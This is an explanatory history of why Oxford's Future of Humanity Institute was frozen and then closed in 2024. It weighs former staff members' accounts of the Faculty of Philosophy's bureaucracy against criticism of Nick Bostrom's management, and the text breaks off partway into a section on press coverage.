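# The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the dispute over who was to blame

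## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and how did it fit into Oxford?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and the University closed it on 16 April 2024. According to FHI's farewell page, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford has never publicly explained the freeze. Its one statement on the closure, which the journalist Tom Ough printed in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), refers only to regular reviews of "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Former staff have offered conflicting explanations.

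### A three-year project

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who became known as a futurist with *The Wired Society* (1978), a book about how computers and telecommunications would change the world. In 2005 he gave Oxford what was then the largest gift in its history, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) puts the gift at more than £70 million, while the student newspaper Cherwell reported $100 million. The money set up the James Martin 21st Century School, later renamed the Oxford Martin School, to bring researchers from different disciplines together on large global problems.

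The School was mainly a funder and a meeting place. According to Times Higher Education's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* (2005), it had a hub of a director, a small administrative staff and about ten fellows, and a set of changeable "spokes", which were research institutes in particular subjects. Nearly all the spokes received three years of funding, based on a project outline with defined objectives. FHI became a spoke, so its staff kept calling it a three-year project long after those years had passed. Other institutes in the School studied ageing or environmental change, while FHI's job was to look for the long-term issues that cut across all of these.

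Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty. He had studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and was a prominent transhumanist, meaning that he favoured using technology to radically extend human lives and abilities. Another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told him that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and Bostrom took his case to the University's development office. According to FHI legend, Bostrom won Martin over when they were seated together at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

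The first grant paid for only a few people. One of the first was Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who arrived in January 2006 and stayed until FHI closed. He also wrote its history from founding to closure, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), usually called the Final Report. He warns on the first page that it is neither unbiased nor complete. This warning matters because most of the figures on FHI's staff and early money come from the Final Report.

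### From human enhancement to AI

FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, had nothing to do with catastrophe. It was the Oxford part of ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of improving human capacities, and FHI worked on cognitive enhancement together with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, its neighbour and ally. Sandberg is candid that the staff produced the required "deliverables" partly to protect time for the questions they cared about more. One of these was existential risk: the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. (The second half of the definition matters, since a collapse that left survivors but no hope of recovery would also count.)

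Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" gave an argument for putting the risk of extinction ahead of problems such as poverty and disease. If future people count as much as present ones, and a civilisation spread across the reachable universe could support an enormous number of good lives, then delaying that expansion would lose a small part of the possible value, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction would therefore matter far more than speeding up expansion. Arguments of this kind became the basis of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They also influenced effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher and one of Bostrom's early hires, helped to found that movement, and its ideas in turn affected how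 FHI chose its topics.

By about 2010 the work on enhancement was winding down. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and the researchers had come to think other subjects were more urgent. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on artificial intelligence kept growing until it displaced the rest, and he published it in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Its case for concern draws on two claims that FHI researchers had already written up academically. First, a highly intelligent system need not have decent aims, because intelligence and goals can vary independently. Second, many different goals are likely to lead to dangerous behaviour unless the designers take care to prevent it. Bostrom's well-known example is a machine given the task of increasing a paperclip factory's output, which improves itself and turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into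 paperclip factories.

The book was a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. FHI had hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, when many AI practitioners still doubted that the field involved any real science. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman also modelled a race between AI developers and found that a winner-takes-all contest can push competitors to favour speed over caution. Technical fixes alone would not solve that problem, and in 2017 Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a programme on AI governance. The programme became FHI's largest team, then left the University in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

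Ord's *The Precipice* followed in March 2020. Sandberg describes it as the first book on existential risk for a wide audience. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly.

Most of this credit comes from FHI's own people, though Sandberg acknowledges that on many topics others did most of the field-building. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and perhaps harmful to the understanding of global risk. FHI's influence is harder to question than the quality of its research, since even Oxford's short statement on the closure recognised its "important contribution" to an emerging field.

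### Money and staff

For its first few years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director. They wrote papers on less relevant subjects to pay the bills and to satisfy the academics around them. For the period from 2005 to 2016, Sandberg divides the funding as follows:

| Source | Share | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 60% | The founding grant and its extensions (£1.3m, 2006–2012), then a programme on future technology (£1.2m, 2012–2014) |
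| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 20% | A joint study of systemic risk in the insurance industry (£0.9m, 2013–2016) |
| Private donors | 20% | Donations from a small number of individuals |

The sums behind this split total a little over £4 million in eleven years. They seem to exclude competitive research grants, which were large by the end of the period. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded them €2 million. When the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) looked at FHI's accounts in early 2017, it found an annual budget of about £1 million, most of it from academic grants that were "lumpy and hard to predict".

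Open Philanthropy soon became the most important funder. Its first large grant, in March 2017, was for £1.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) explains that £1 million of this would go into reserves, then only £327,000, so that FHI could offer people jobs without waiting to hear about a grant. The foundation admired Bostrom and thought his book the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date, but it had reservations, including that junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior figure and got relatively little guidance from Bostrom. The page is better evidence about supervision at FHI than recollections from after the closure, because a friendly funder wrote it three years before the freeze and FHI's staff reviewed it before publication.

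The second award, in 2018, was much larger, and was the largest donation in the Faculty's history. The Final Report gives it as £13.3 million, but the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes it as "up to" that amount, with £6 million up front and the rest earmarked for recruiting staff. *Future of Humanity Institute*, the page published by the funder, Open Philanthropy, gives a maximum of £13.4 million over three years and also makes the remainder conditional on successful hiring. If FHI had drawn all of it on schedule, the award alone would have brought in about £4.5 million a year, more than four times the institute's whole budget as of early 2017.

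Much of the grant was in effect a hiring budget, which FHI could spend only as fast as Oxford could appoint people. A large part remained unspent. The money supported work on AI and biosecurity, scholarships for up to eight doctoral students, and the new Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore. FHI reached its peak of around 40 staff just before the pandemic, along with a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors.

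### A guest in the Faculty of Philosophy

Funders could give FHI money, but the Faculty employed its staff. Faculty staff interviewed Sandberg in the Faculty's Ryle Room in July 2005, and outside academics continued to sit on FHI's appointment panels. Grants went into an account within the Faculty, and FHI could not spend them until the Faculty's administrators had processed them, even if the funder and the University had already approved them. New recruits' salaries also had to fit Oxford's pay structure, however much a donor had offered. FHI chose its own research and raised most of its own funds, but it needed the Faculty, which had other priorities, to hire staff and process grants.

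This arrangement can work for a philosopher with three assistants, but it suited the later FHI much less. Its researchers came from computer science, mathematics and economics as well as philosophy. Ough reports that it ended up with many more non-philosophers than philosophers and grew larger than the body that housed it. Sandberg complains that it was nearly impossible to appoint someone to a senior post if their discipline belonged to another faculty.

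FHI's researchers also did not have to teach. Bostrom wanted to spare them the ordinary distractions of academic life, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the traditional way. This freedom was a large part of the attraction for them, but it also gave them few everyday reasons to deal with the Faculty's philosophers. The two groups did not share offices either. FHI worked from Littlegate House, a drab office building it shared with the Uehiro Centre, until it moved to Trajan House on the outskirts of Oxford in 2021.

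Contracts at the institute usually ran for two or three years. Sandberg argues that short terms were the only way to take a chance on unproven people, because dismissing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible". He estimates that the institute offered perhaps 30% of recruits an extension. Short contracts also meant that the institute had to keep hiring to stay the same size, so a hiring freeze would shrink it within a few years without any dismissals.

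The Oxford Martin School might have been a second source of support inside the University, but its funding of FHI ended in 2015. Many researchers still kept close ties with the School. By the time of the large grants, FHI depended on outside donors for its money and on the Faculty for nearly everything else. The Faculty also administered another unusual institute, the Global Priorities Institute, which was younger, shared some of FHI's interests and outlived it. Ough describes it as "less zany" and easier for other academics to read.

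### Who was there, and when

The dispute over the closure rests heavily on the word of a few former members, and their time at FHI covered very different periods.

| Person | Role | Time at FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Founder and director | 2005 to the closure |
| Anders Sandberg | Researcher, author of the Final Report | January 2006 to the closure |
| Toby Ord | Researcher, author of *The Precipice* | An early hire, to the closure |
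| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator and senior manager | Early 2010s |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Mathematician, led the Research Scholars Programme | Publishing with FHI by 2015; resigned August 2021 |
| Carrick Flynn | Volunteer, then administrator, then assistant director for AI governance | There by 2017 |
| Tanya Singh | Senior operations roles, at times Bostrom's executive assistant | 2017 to June 2022 |

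Ó hÉigeartaigh dealt with the Faculty while FHI was still fairly small. In 2012 he helped to start a sister institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his University of Cambridge profile lists him as its founding executive director. He can describe how relations with the Faculty began to go wrong, but he has no first-hand knowledge of the freeze. Flynn was at FHI during its years of growth. He had a law degree from Yale and began by volunteering for the most menial office tasks. CSET's *Carrick Flynn*, a staff page from the Georgetown research centre where he later worked, lists him as founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

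Singh and Cotton-Barratt both saw the growth and the start of the freeze. Singh worked on the administrative side, and Cotton-Barratt headed a programme that depended on recruiting. Only Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord were there from the early years to the end. Bostrom was the director, and some of the others criticise his management.

All seven worked for FHI. Nobody from the Faculty has given a comparable account. Chris Timpson, who became the Faculty's chair in 2018, declined Ough's request for comment.

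## What happened between the freeze of 2020 and the closure of April 2024?

In 2019, before the hiring freeze, FHI's staff held a brainstorm on "existential risks" to the institute itself, adding dangers to a shared document and voting on them. *The Misfit Prodigy*, the chapter on FHI in Ough (2025), quotes a veteran of the institute who took part. Many people suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. Someone else warned that too much of FHI's research ended up in private Google documents and never reached anyone. That warning got ten votes, compared with fifteen for the most popular suggestion. The list itself also seems to have stayed in a private document without reaching anyone else.

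Administration was already getting harder. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when rules and procedures were increasing. Administrative difficulties also stopped the expansion of a COVID-19 forecasting project led by the researcher Jan Kulveit. According to Sandberg, FHI's forecasters advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day during the first wave. Kulveit wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the University would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The plan to warn of a second wave probably dates from before late 2020, so the freeze seems to have worsened a problem that FHI already had.

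### The freeze

In late 2020 FHI lost the ability to hire. Ough reports that it could take on no new staff or research scholars, and that this came as a shock despite what people had written in 2019. FHI also had to stop raising funds.

The accounts differ on who was responsible for the freeze. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing notice attributes it to the Faculty, "starting in 2020", as does Sandberg in the Final Report. Ough attributes it to the University. The dates are compatible, but who imposed the freeze matters, because a department restricting an institute it administers differs from the University's leadership stepping in. FHI's version is probably more reliable, since its staff dealt with the Faculty constantly, while Ough often seems to use "the university" for any part of Oxford. Still, FHI's staff were in a dispute with the Faculty when they wrote the notice, and Oxford's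 public statement does not settle the matter.

The freeze was not total. Ough describes occasional thaws, which FHI had to negotiate, and Sandberg writes of "hiring freezes" in the plural, which would fit a restriction that came and went. An occasional exception might let an institute replace a key person, but would do little for the Research Scholars Programme, which needed a regular intake.

Money was not the immediate problem, since a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant remained unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and, later, to its freezes, so FHI was probably behind on its spending before 2020. He does not say how much was unspent, and the amount could include both money in FHI's account and money that Open Philanthropy had promised but not yet paid. The later payments depended on recruitment, so a hiring freeze would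 also have held them back.

The hiring ban probably did much more damage than the fundraising ban, at least at first, because the institute could not spend the money it had and so did not urgently need more.

### An appeal to the vice-chancellor

FHI then tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to the vice-chancellor, who runs the University. Staff told Ough that Oxford did not welcome this. Ough gives no exact date for the approach but places it before August 2021.

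Open Philanthropy was an obvious choice of messenger because it was FHI's biggest donor, but the choice was risky. The Faculty could easily have seen the request as an attempt to use a donor's money against it. Only FHI's side has described the vice-chancellor's reaction, and Ough quotes nobody from the foundation or the vice-chancellor's office. FHI did not get the freedom it wanted, and the freeze was still in force a year later.

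In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt, who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned with a letter that criticised Bostrom's management. The programme had already stopped taking new scholars.

### The AI governance team leaves

FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left the same year. It had been part of FHI since 2018 under Allan Dafoe. According to Sandberg, it left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty's administrators had imposed.

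The team gave a more specific explanation at the time. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, and the University told the team that he could not hold posts at both. GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment, so its members decided to form an independent nonprofit. They had considered this before, partly because a nonprofit would involve much less administration, and most of them worked at other institutions anyway.

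Sandberg's version is therefore too simple. Bureaucracy was one of the team's reasons for leaving, but the immediate cause was Dafoe's new job, and the rule that forced the choice came from the University. Leaving did help, though. GovAI's staff wrote in their annual report for 2021 that they now had more flexibility in hiring and fundraising, which FHI could no longer do freely. GovAI took offices in the same building as FHI.

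### Trajan House

After the worst of the pandemic, FHI's staff reassembled in Trajan House, which they shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and other nonprofits with similar aims. The building overlooked a graveyard, and Bostrom called it "Corpsewatch Manor".

The new rooms were not much bigger than the old ones, and unopened boxes sat in them for months. The building had a nap room, but Ough reports that University employees could not use it, for bureaucratic reasons. This was a daily reminder to FHI's staff that they were University employees and most of their neighbours were not. Senior researchers also came in less often.

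FHI still produced research. Sandberg lists a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which FHI co-wrote, and a new programme on digital minds, led by Robert Long, which examined what AI sentience would mean for ethics and policy. Several junior researchers went on secondment to government. But FHI was losing both lead researchers and junior staff, and Sandberg considers the loss of the juniors especially serious. People on short contracts had to think about their next job soon after they arrived, and an institute under a hiring freeze could not offer them much of a future.

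The operations staff were under even more strain. Tanya Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days. When she left in June 2022, according to Ough, FHI's headcount was back to where it had been when she arrived in 2017. The freeze does not account for all of that decline, because GovAI, its largest team, had also left. The Faculty replaced Singh with a part-time administrator on secondment.

In the same year FHI lost the ability to update its own website. The site still carried the mission statement from 2020, which called FHI "a unique world-leading research center", while FHI's seminars were tailing off. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that it felt as if FHI "was dying a slow death". Brief hopes of new money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried ended when his business collapsed in the autumn of 2022. For much of 2023 FHI had no working director,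 because the University had suspended Bostrom while it investigated an offensive email he had written in 1996.

### Plans to save the institute

FHI's senior staff spent these years looking for a way out. Ough describes four plans, without dating them.

The least disruptive option was to appoint a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, who would have kept control of the research. This might have improved FHI's dealings with the Faculty, but the Faculty would still have controlled hiring and grants.

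The staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, which are self-governing and employ their own people. That would have given FHI a different host while keeping the Oxford name. A third option was to leave the University altogether, as GovAI had done. Ough reports that staff were reluctant to leave because they valued their association with Oxford. The name had helped to make strange-sounding subjects respectable, and an independent FHI would have lost it.

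The plan that seems to have got furthest was a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, since FHI held actual discussions about it. FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the move, but Ough does not name the people who suspected this or describe anything that Philosophy did to block the transfer. Physics may simply not have wanted an institute with a difficult administrative history and few physicists. Without an account from either faculty, there is no good way to tell which explanation is right.

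### The last months

In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Even a three-year contract signed just before the freeze would have expired around then.

The Macrostrategy Research Initiative appeared on the British company register in August 2023, some months before the decision on contracts. Its director was Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI, and Bostrom's press page, *Media resources and contact information*, names Bostrom as its founder. "Macrostrategy" was FHI's word for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. The timing does not show that Bostrom knew what was coming, because by then he had plenty of reasons to want to work elsewhere.

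Outsiders began to notice signs of FHI's closure in early 2024. Before Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* came out in late March, a user of an effective altruism forum noticed that the biography on his website now described FHI in the past tense. Bostrom had written that the institute had "basically served out its purpose" and that the local bureaucracy had become "increasingly stifling". The user asked whether anyone in Oxford could confirm that FHI had closed. Others pointed out that there had been no news on FHI's website since 2021.

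Hammond found out in March, when a University IT worker interrupted him at his desk in Trajan House, said "FHI is closing down," and asked him to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that he was not even surprised to hear it that way. His account seems slightly inconsistent with the Final Report, in which Sandberg writes that the Faculty had "announced" its decision on contracts in late 2023. Perhaps the news had not reached everyone, or people knew their contracts would end but not that the University would formally close the institute. Bostrom, who was in an Alpine chalet working on a book, had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out" and said the end came as a relief.

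By April the staff were preparing their farewells. Sandberg deposited the Final Report in Oxford's research repository on 12 April, four days before the closure. The report mentions a song based on one of Bostrom's poems about FHI, whose makers had already released it as a "farewell" to the institute, so the news had spread beyond the staff.

The University closed FHI on 16 April 2024, telling Bostrom that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Ord organised a trip to the Holly Bush, an Oxford pub. The staff now call the trip FHI's "wake". He gave the eulogy and afterwards put a four-paragraph notice of the closure on FHI's website. At Trajan House, University staff told the other residents not to use the empty room.

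### Where the staff went

Bostrom left Oxford, where he had been a professor since 2008, and became director of research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. "I feel I've had my fill of academia," he told Ough. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new institute in Stockholm with a similarly broad range of subjects.

Ord first went to the Oxford Martin School, FHI's original funder, to work on AI governance. By 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar, were at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought is in Oxford but is not affiliated with the University. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, stayed at FHI until the end and then continued to work on AI strategy. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI.

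The Faculty also remained interested in the subject. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab, to be housed in the Faculty, and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI, but the only evidence he offers is the similar description. The lab had an entirely new staff and much stronger ties to classical philosophy than FHI had.

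## Why do former staff disagree about who was at fault?

The day after FHI closed, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum posted a link to the Final Report, and former staff began arguing in the comments about who was to blame. Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom's poor handling of the Faculty was probably the biggest single cause. Other former staff put more weight on how badly FHI and the Faculty suited each other, especially once the institute had grown.

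These explanations are compatible, and Sandberg has endorsed all of them at various points. The former staff disagree mainly about how much weight to give each one, and people who worked at FHI in different years saw different parts of what happened.

### "Gradual suffocation"

Sandberg writes that FHI's final years suffered from "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy", and Singh called it "death by a thousand paper cuts". In their view, FHI needed to move fast, but the Faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly.

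The best-known evidence for this is a joke among FHI's staff, who defined one "Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails. That is how many it took to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account within the Faculty. In the comments on Sandberg's report, Flynn confirmed that he was the administrator involved and that the number was not exaggerated.

Something had clearly gone wrong with that grant, but the number of emails is weak evidence about whose fault it was. Neither Flynn nor Sandberg breaks down how many came from the Faculty or what they were about, and a grant that became a standing joke was presumably much worse than usual. Sandberg tells the story as part of FHI's final years, but it probably happened before the freeze, since Flynn was at FHI by 2017 and worked there for three and a half years. The story therefore supports the complaint that the Faculty was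 slow more than the stronger claim that the Faculty was trying to get rid of FHI.

A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that the Faculty's slowness once cost FHI a new hire. The COVID-19 forecasting grant, which Oxford found too difficult to accept, had higher stakes. Kulveit called the episode "quite frustrating" because his team had the forecasters and some idea of what was coming. He attributed it to "some mismatch" between the speed of the crisis and how fast academia processes grants, and he worried that the same thing would happen with other risks FHI studied. His criticism applied to universities in general, and he did not accuse anyone in the Faculty of hostility.

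All the former staff Ough interviewed for his 2024 article believed Oxford designed the freeze and other restrictions to throttle their work. Bostrom said Oxford introduced new procedures in 2019 and 2020 "to throw sand into the gears". Several people said relations worsened when Timpson became the Faculty's chair in 2018.

The Faculty's new chair took over in 2018, which was also the year of Open Philanthropy's second grant and the launch of the Research Scholars Programme. The Faculty's workload from FHI must have jumped at about the same time, so the timing is consistent with either a hostile chair or an overloaded office. Ough gives no example of anything Timpson did to FHI, and Timpson has not given his side.

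### Bostrom's management

Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI from 2011 to 2015 and spent much of that time dealing with the Faculty. In the Sandberg thread, a reader asked whether Oxford had feared for its reputation, envied FHI's funding, wanted to siphon off its money or was just incompetent. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he expected "garden variety incompetence on Bostrom's part" in managing the relationship to be a large part of the answer. He later explained that he had taken the phrase from the question because he was frustrated that every suggestion blamed the University.

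Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and was not on FHI's staff, objected strongly. He thought FHI had to accept conflict with the University to stay independent. He argued that other institutes in similar positions, including the Cambridge centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh went on to run, had given in to the pressure and lost their intellectual integrity. If Habryka was right, FHI's bad relationship with the Faculty was partly a sign that Bostrom was doing his job.

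Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that most of the fights had little to do with independence. He said Bostrom was stubborn about a huge range of things, including fonts and expensive cups, and refused to follow procedures that would not have hindered anyone's research. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought an institute with weird ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways.

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an example from 2011. When he arrived, FHI's staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator once a month to talk through FHI's plans, and nearly all of them turned out to be possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a process it had been ignoring, or tell someone who needed to know. Its failure to do so had been causing the administrator a lot of extra work. Once the meetings began, the administrator regularly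 worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

This is probably the most informative story about the dispute, because it describes a specific problem, a simple remedy and the result. But FHI was still small in 2011, Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing his own success, and he expects that the friction later became too entrenched for the same remedy to work. His knowledge extends past 2015, though, since he was still working with Oxford to find solutions for FHI in 2022.

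He thinks Oxford was partly at fault. He wrote that its administration was not good and had behaved "very badly at points", and he compared the relationship to a failing marriage in which each side sees everything the other does in the worst light. But he thought Oxford had behaved much as one would expect of a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. In his view, Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to base FHI there and benefited from its reputation, so Bostrom should have learned to work within its rules or moved the institute elsewhere.

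Flynn defended Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom he credited with helping to keep FHI alive. He still divided the blame differently, but he asked people to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience seriously. Flynn had also managed relations with the Faculty, and said it was like being caught between a belt grinder and "another bigger belt grinder". If the bigger one was Oxford, the other was presumably FHI's own leadership, so he seems to have felt pressure from both sides even though he wrote that Oxford killed FHI.

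Habryka then talked privately to other people from FHI and partly changed his mind. He accepted that some people were rewriting history to turn the University into a "boogeyman", and that a lack of empathy and practicality in dealing with it had hurt both the University and FHI. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh still disagreed about much else. His concession carries some weight because he had started out firmly on Bostrom's side and was persuaded partly by insiders.

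The Faculty's complaints about FHI were mostly petty. According to Ough, it criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These complaints would not justify freezing an institute's hiring, but an administrator who dealt with them every week might well stop doing FHI favours.

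Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021 is better evidence about Bostrom's management than most of the later testimony, because he wrote it while FHI still had a chance of recovering. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University, and that this had harmed the institute. Cotton-Barratt had seen what the freeze did to his own programme, and the letter's gentle tone makes it hard to dismiss as spite. He told Ough in 2024 that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI" and that he had hoped the letter would help the institute improve.

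He had shared the letter with FHI's staff and some allies, and someone else passed it on to the Faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it "set us back administratively by about a year". He attributed it to effective altruism's culture of extreme openness. The leak may well have done damage, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which was already months old. Ough does not report any answer from Bostrom to the criticisms themselves.

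Other accounts support the claim that Bostrom neglected FHI's relationship with the Faculty. Singh, his sometime assistant, said she knocked on his office door only seven or eight times in five years, because interruptions would ruin his day. Ough writes that, by all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty. An anonymous forum post in 2023 claimed that he had gone through five to ten administrators in a decade because of his micromanagement, though that figure is hard to check. A scholar who was at FHI from 2018 to 2020 replied that nobody had talked then of Bostrom stepping down, although everyone knew that FHI had severe operational problems. Ó hÉigeartaigh also replied, and gave Bostrom much of the credit for making FHI unlike anywhere else in academia.

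Cremer, the former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" had overridden the signs that things were going wrong. She thought his stubbornness was good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that had to deal with politics. Ough reports no particular decision that she had in mind, so her testimony adds little evidence for the complaint.

In a passage Sandberg quotes, Bostrom praises the "heroic efforts" of FHI's operations staff and contrasts their calibre with that of "typical university administrators". Ó hÉigeartaigh thought FHI praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed the problems that made those hours necessary, and this was one of his reasons for leaving. Flynn had mixed feelings about these efforts because he had seen the work damage his colleagues' health. If the people who processed FHI's grants could tell that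 Bostrom had a low opinion of university administrators, that probably hurt FHI's relations with them.

The most damaging evidence against FHI is in the "Where we failed" section of the Final Report, where Sandberg admits that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. He says its staff several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the University because they misjudged how people would take a message. He also thinks that FHI kept its early, informal way of working for too long and "somewhat failed" to build a better structure as it grew. Sandberg was loyal to the institute and blamed the Faculty elsewhere in the report, so he had little reason to invent failings on his own side.

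### An institute too big for its host

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the institute and the Faculty valued different things. He told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was highly cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". He left before the big expansion and the freeze, so he cannot say what finally went wrong, but he saw the two growing more distant while relations were supposedly better.

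FHI's early output supports him. Sandberg reports that between November 2005 and July 2007 its handful of researchers produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Later donors attached fewer conditions to their money, which eased the pressure to publish. FHI then produced less of what the Faculty valued, just as it began to demand more of the Faculty's time.

FHI and the Faculty also hired differently. Bostrom caricatured the Faculty's approach as appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy, then replacing them with another ancient philosophy teacher when they retired 40 years later. He wanted to be able to change direction and recruit accordingly. This made more work for the people who processed the appointments. If nearly all of FHI's 40 or so staff at its peak were on short contracts, about 13 to 20 contracts would have run out every year, and the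 Faculty would have had to process an extension or a new appointment for each.

In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a post on his blog, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef, where old institutions have hardened on top of one another and left nooks for colourful fish to hide in. FHI was one of those fish, and it "grew too big for its hole". It could then either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours. He concludes that a growing organisation has to expand its relationships with those around it as well as its internal structure. The comparison makes the Faculty look less at fault than his talk of suffocation does, since a reef does not set out to harm a fish. It also implies that FHI was partly responsible, because it outgrew its place.

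After the closure, an online commenter citing only gossip gave a more specific version of this explanation. The commenter said much of the trouble came from the rapid growth of the AI governance team and the Research Scholars Programme, because both hired many junior people and the University disliked that. The commenter thought Oxford's bureaucracy was terrible anyway, and said it had once told FHI to remove some plants because the University could not commit to watering them. Someone else objected that the rumour was misleading or only a small part of the story, but did not say what the rest was.

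The timing fits the rumour fairly well. Both programmes grew in the few years before the freeze, which stopped the kind of hiring they depended on. But growth after 2017 cannot explain the quarrels that Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2011. It more likely made an existing problem much worse, because more hiring meant more Faculty paperwork, which FHI had never handled well.

### What Oxford has said

Oxford issued its public statement on the closure in two versions. In one, it told the philosophy blog Daily Nous that it had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, and thanked the research team. The other, which contains the line about regular reviews, was its only reply to a detailed set of questions from Ough. In both versions, Oxford predicts that researchers elsewhere in the university will carry on with the subject, and it doesn't mention the freeze.

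Bostrom says Oxford told him privately that the reason was its lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted his account, and the reason at least fits what Sandberg writes about the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring. Both sides therefore seem to agree that FHI created more work than the Faculty could handle.

Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh would disagree about who caused the administrative burden. Flynn could point to his 308 emails and argue that the Faculty created its own work. Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that FHI used up the Faculty's time on pointless battles. A university can also fix a shortage of administrators, and Oxford's explanation does not cover why it didn't hire more of them for an institute that had brought in so much money.

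One former staff member recalled that the Faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, more than a year after the freeze began and before Oxford closed the institute, but never heard the outcome. The review's findings would be much better evidence of the Faculty's reasons than anything FHI's staff can supply.

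## Did scandal or hostility to the institute's ideas bring about the closure?

Much of the press coverage in April 2024 was about scandal. Journalists and critics brought up a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996, a donation from Elon Musk, the fraud of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and the accusation that FHI's ideas were a form of eugenics. Hardly any of them said outright that these caused the closure. The email and the fraud became public about two years after the freeze began, so neither can have caused it, though either might have influenced the decision on contracts in late 2023.

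### What the press and critics claimed

The Guardian ran two pieces that month. The first, headlined "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher", retold the scandals of effective altruism and quoted Bostrom's complaint about bureaucracy. The second had "eugenics on steroids" in its headline.

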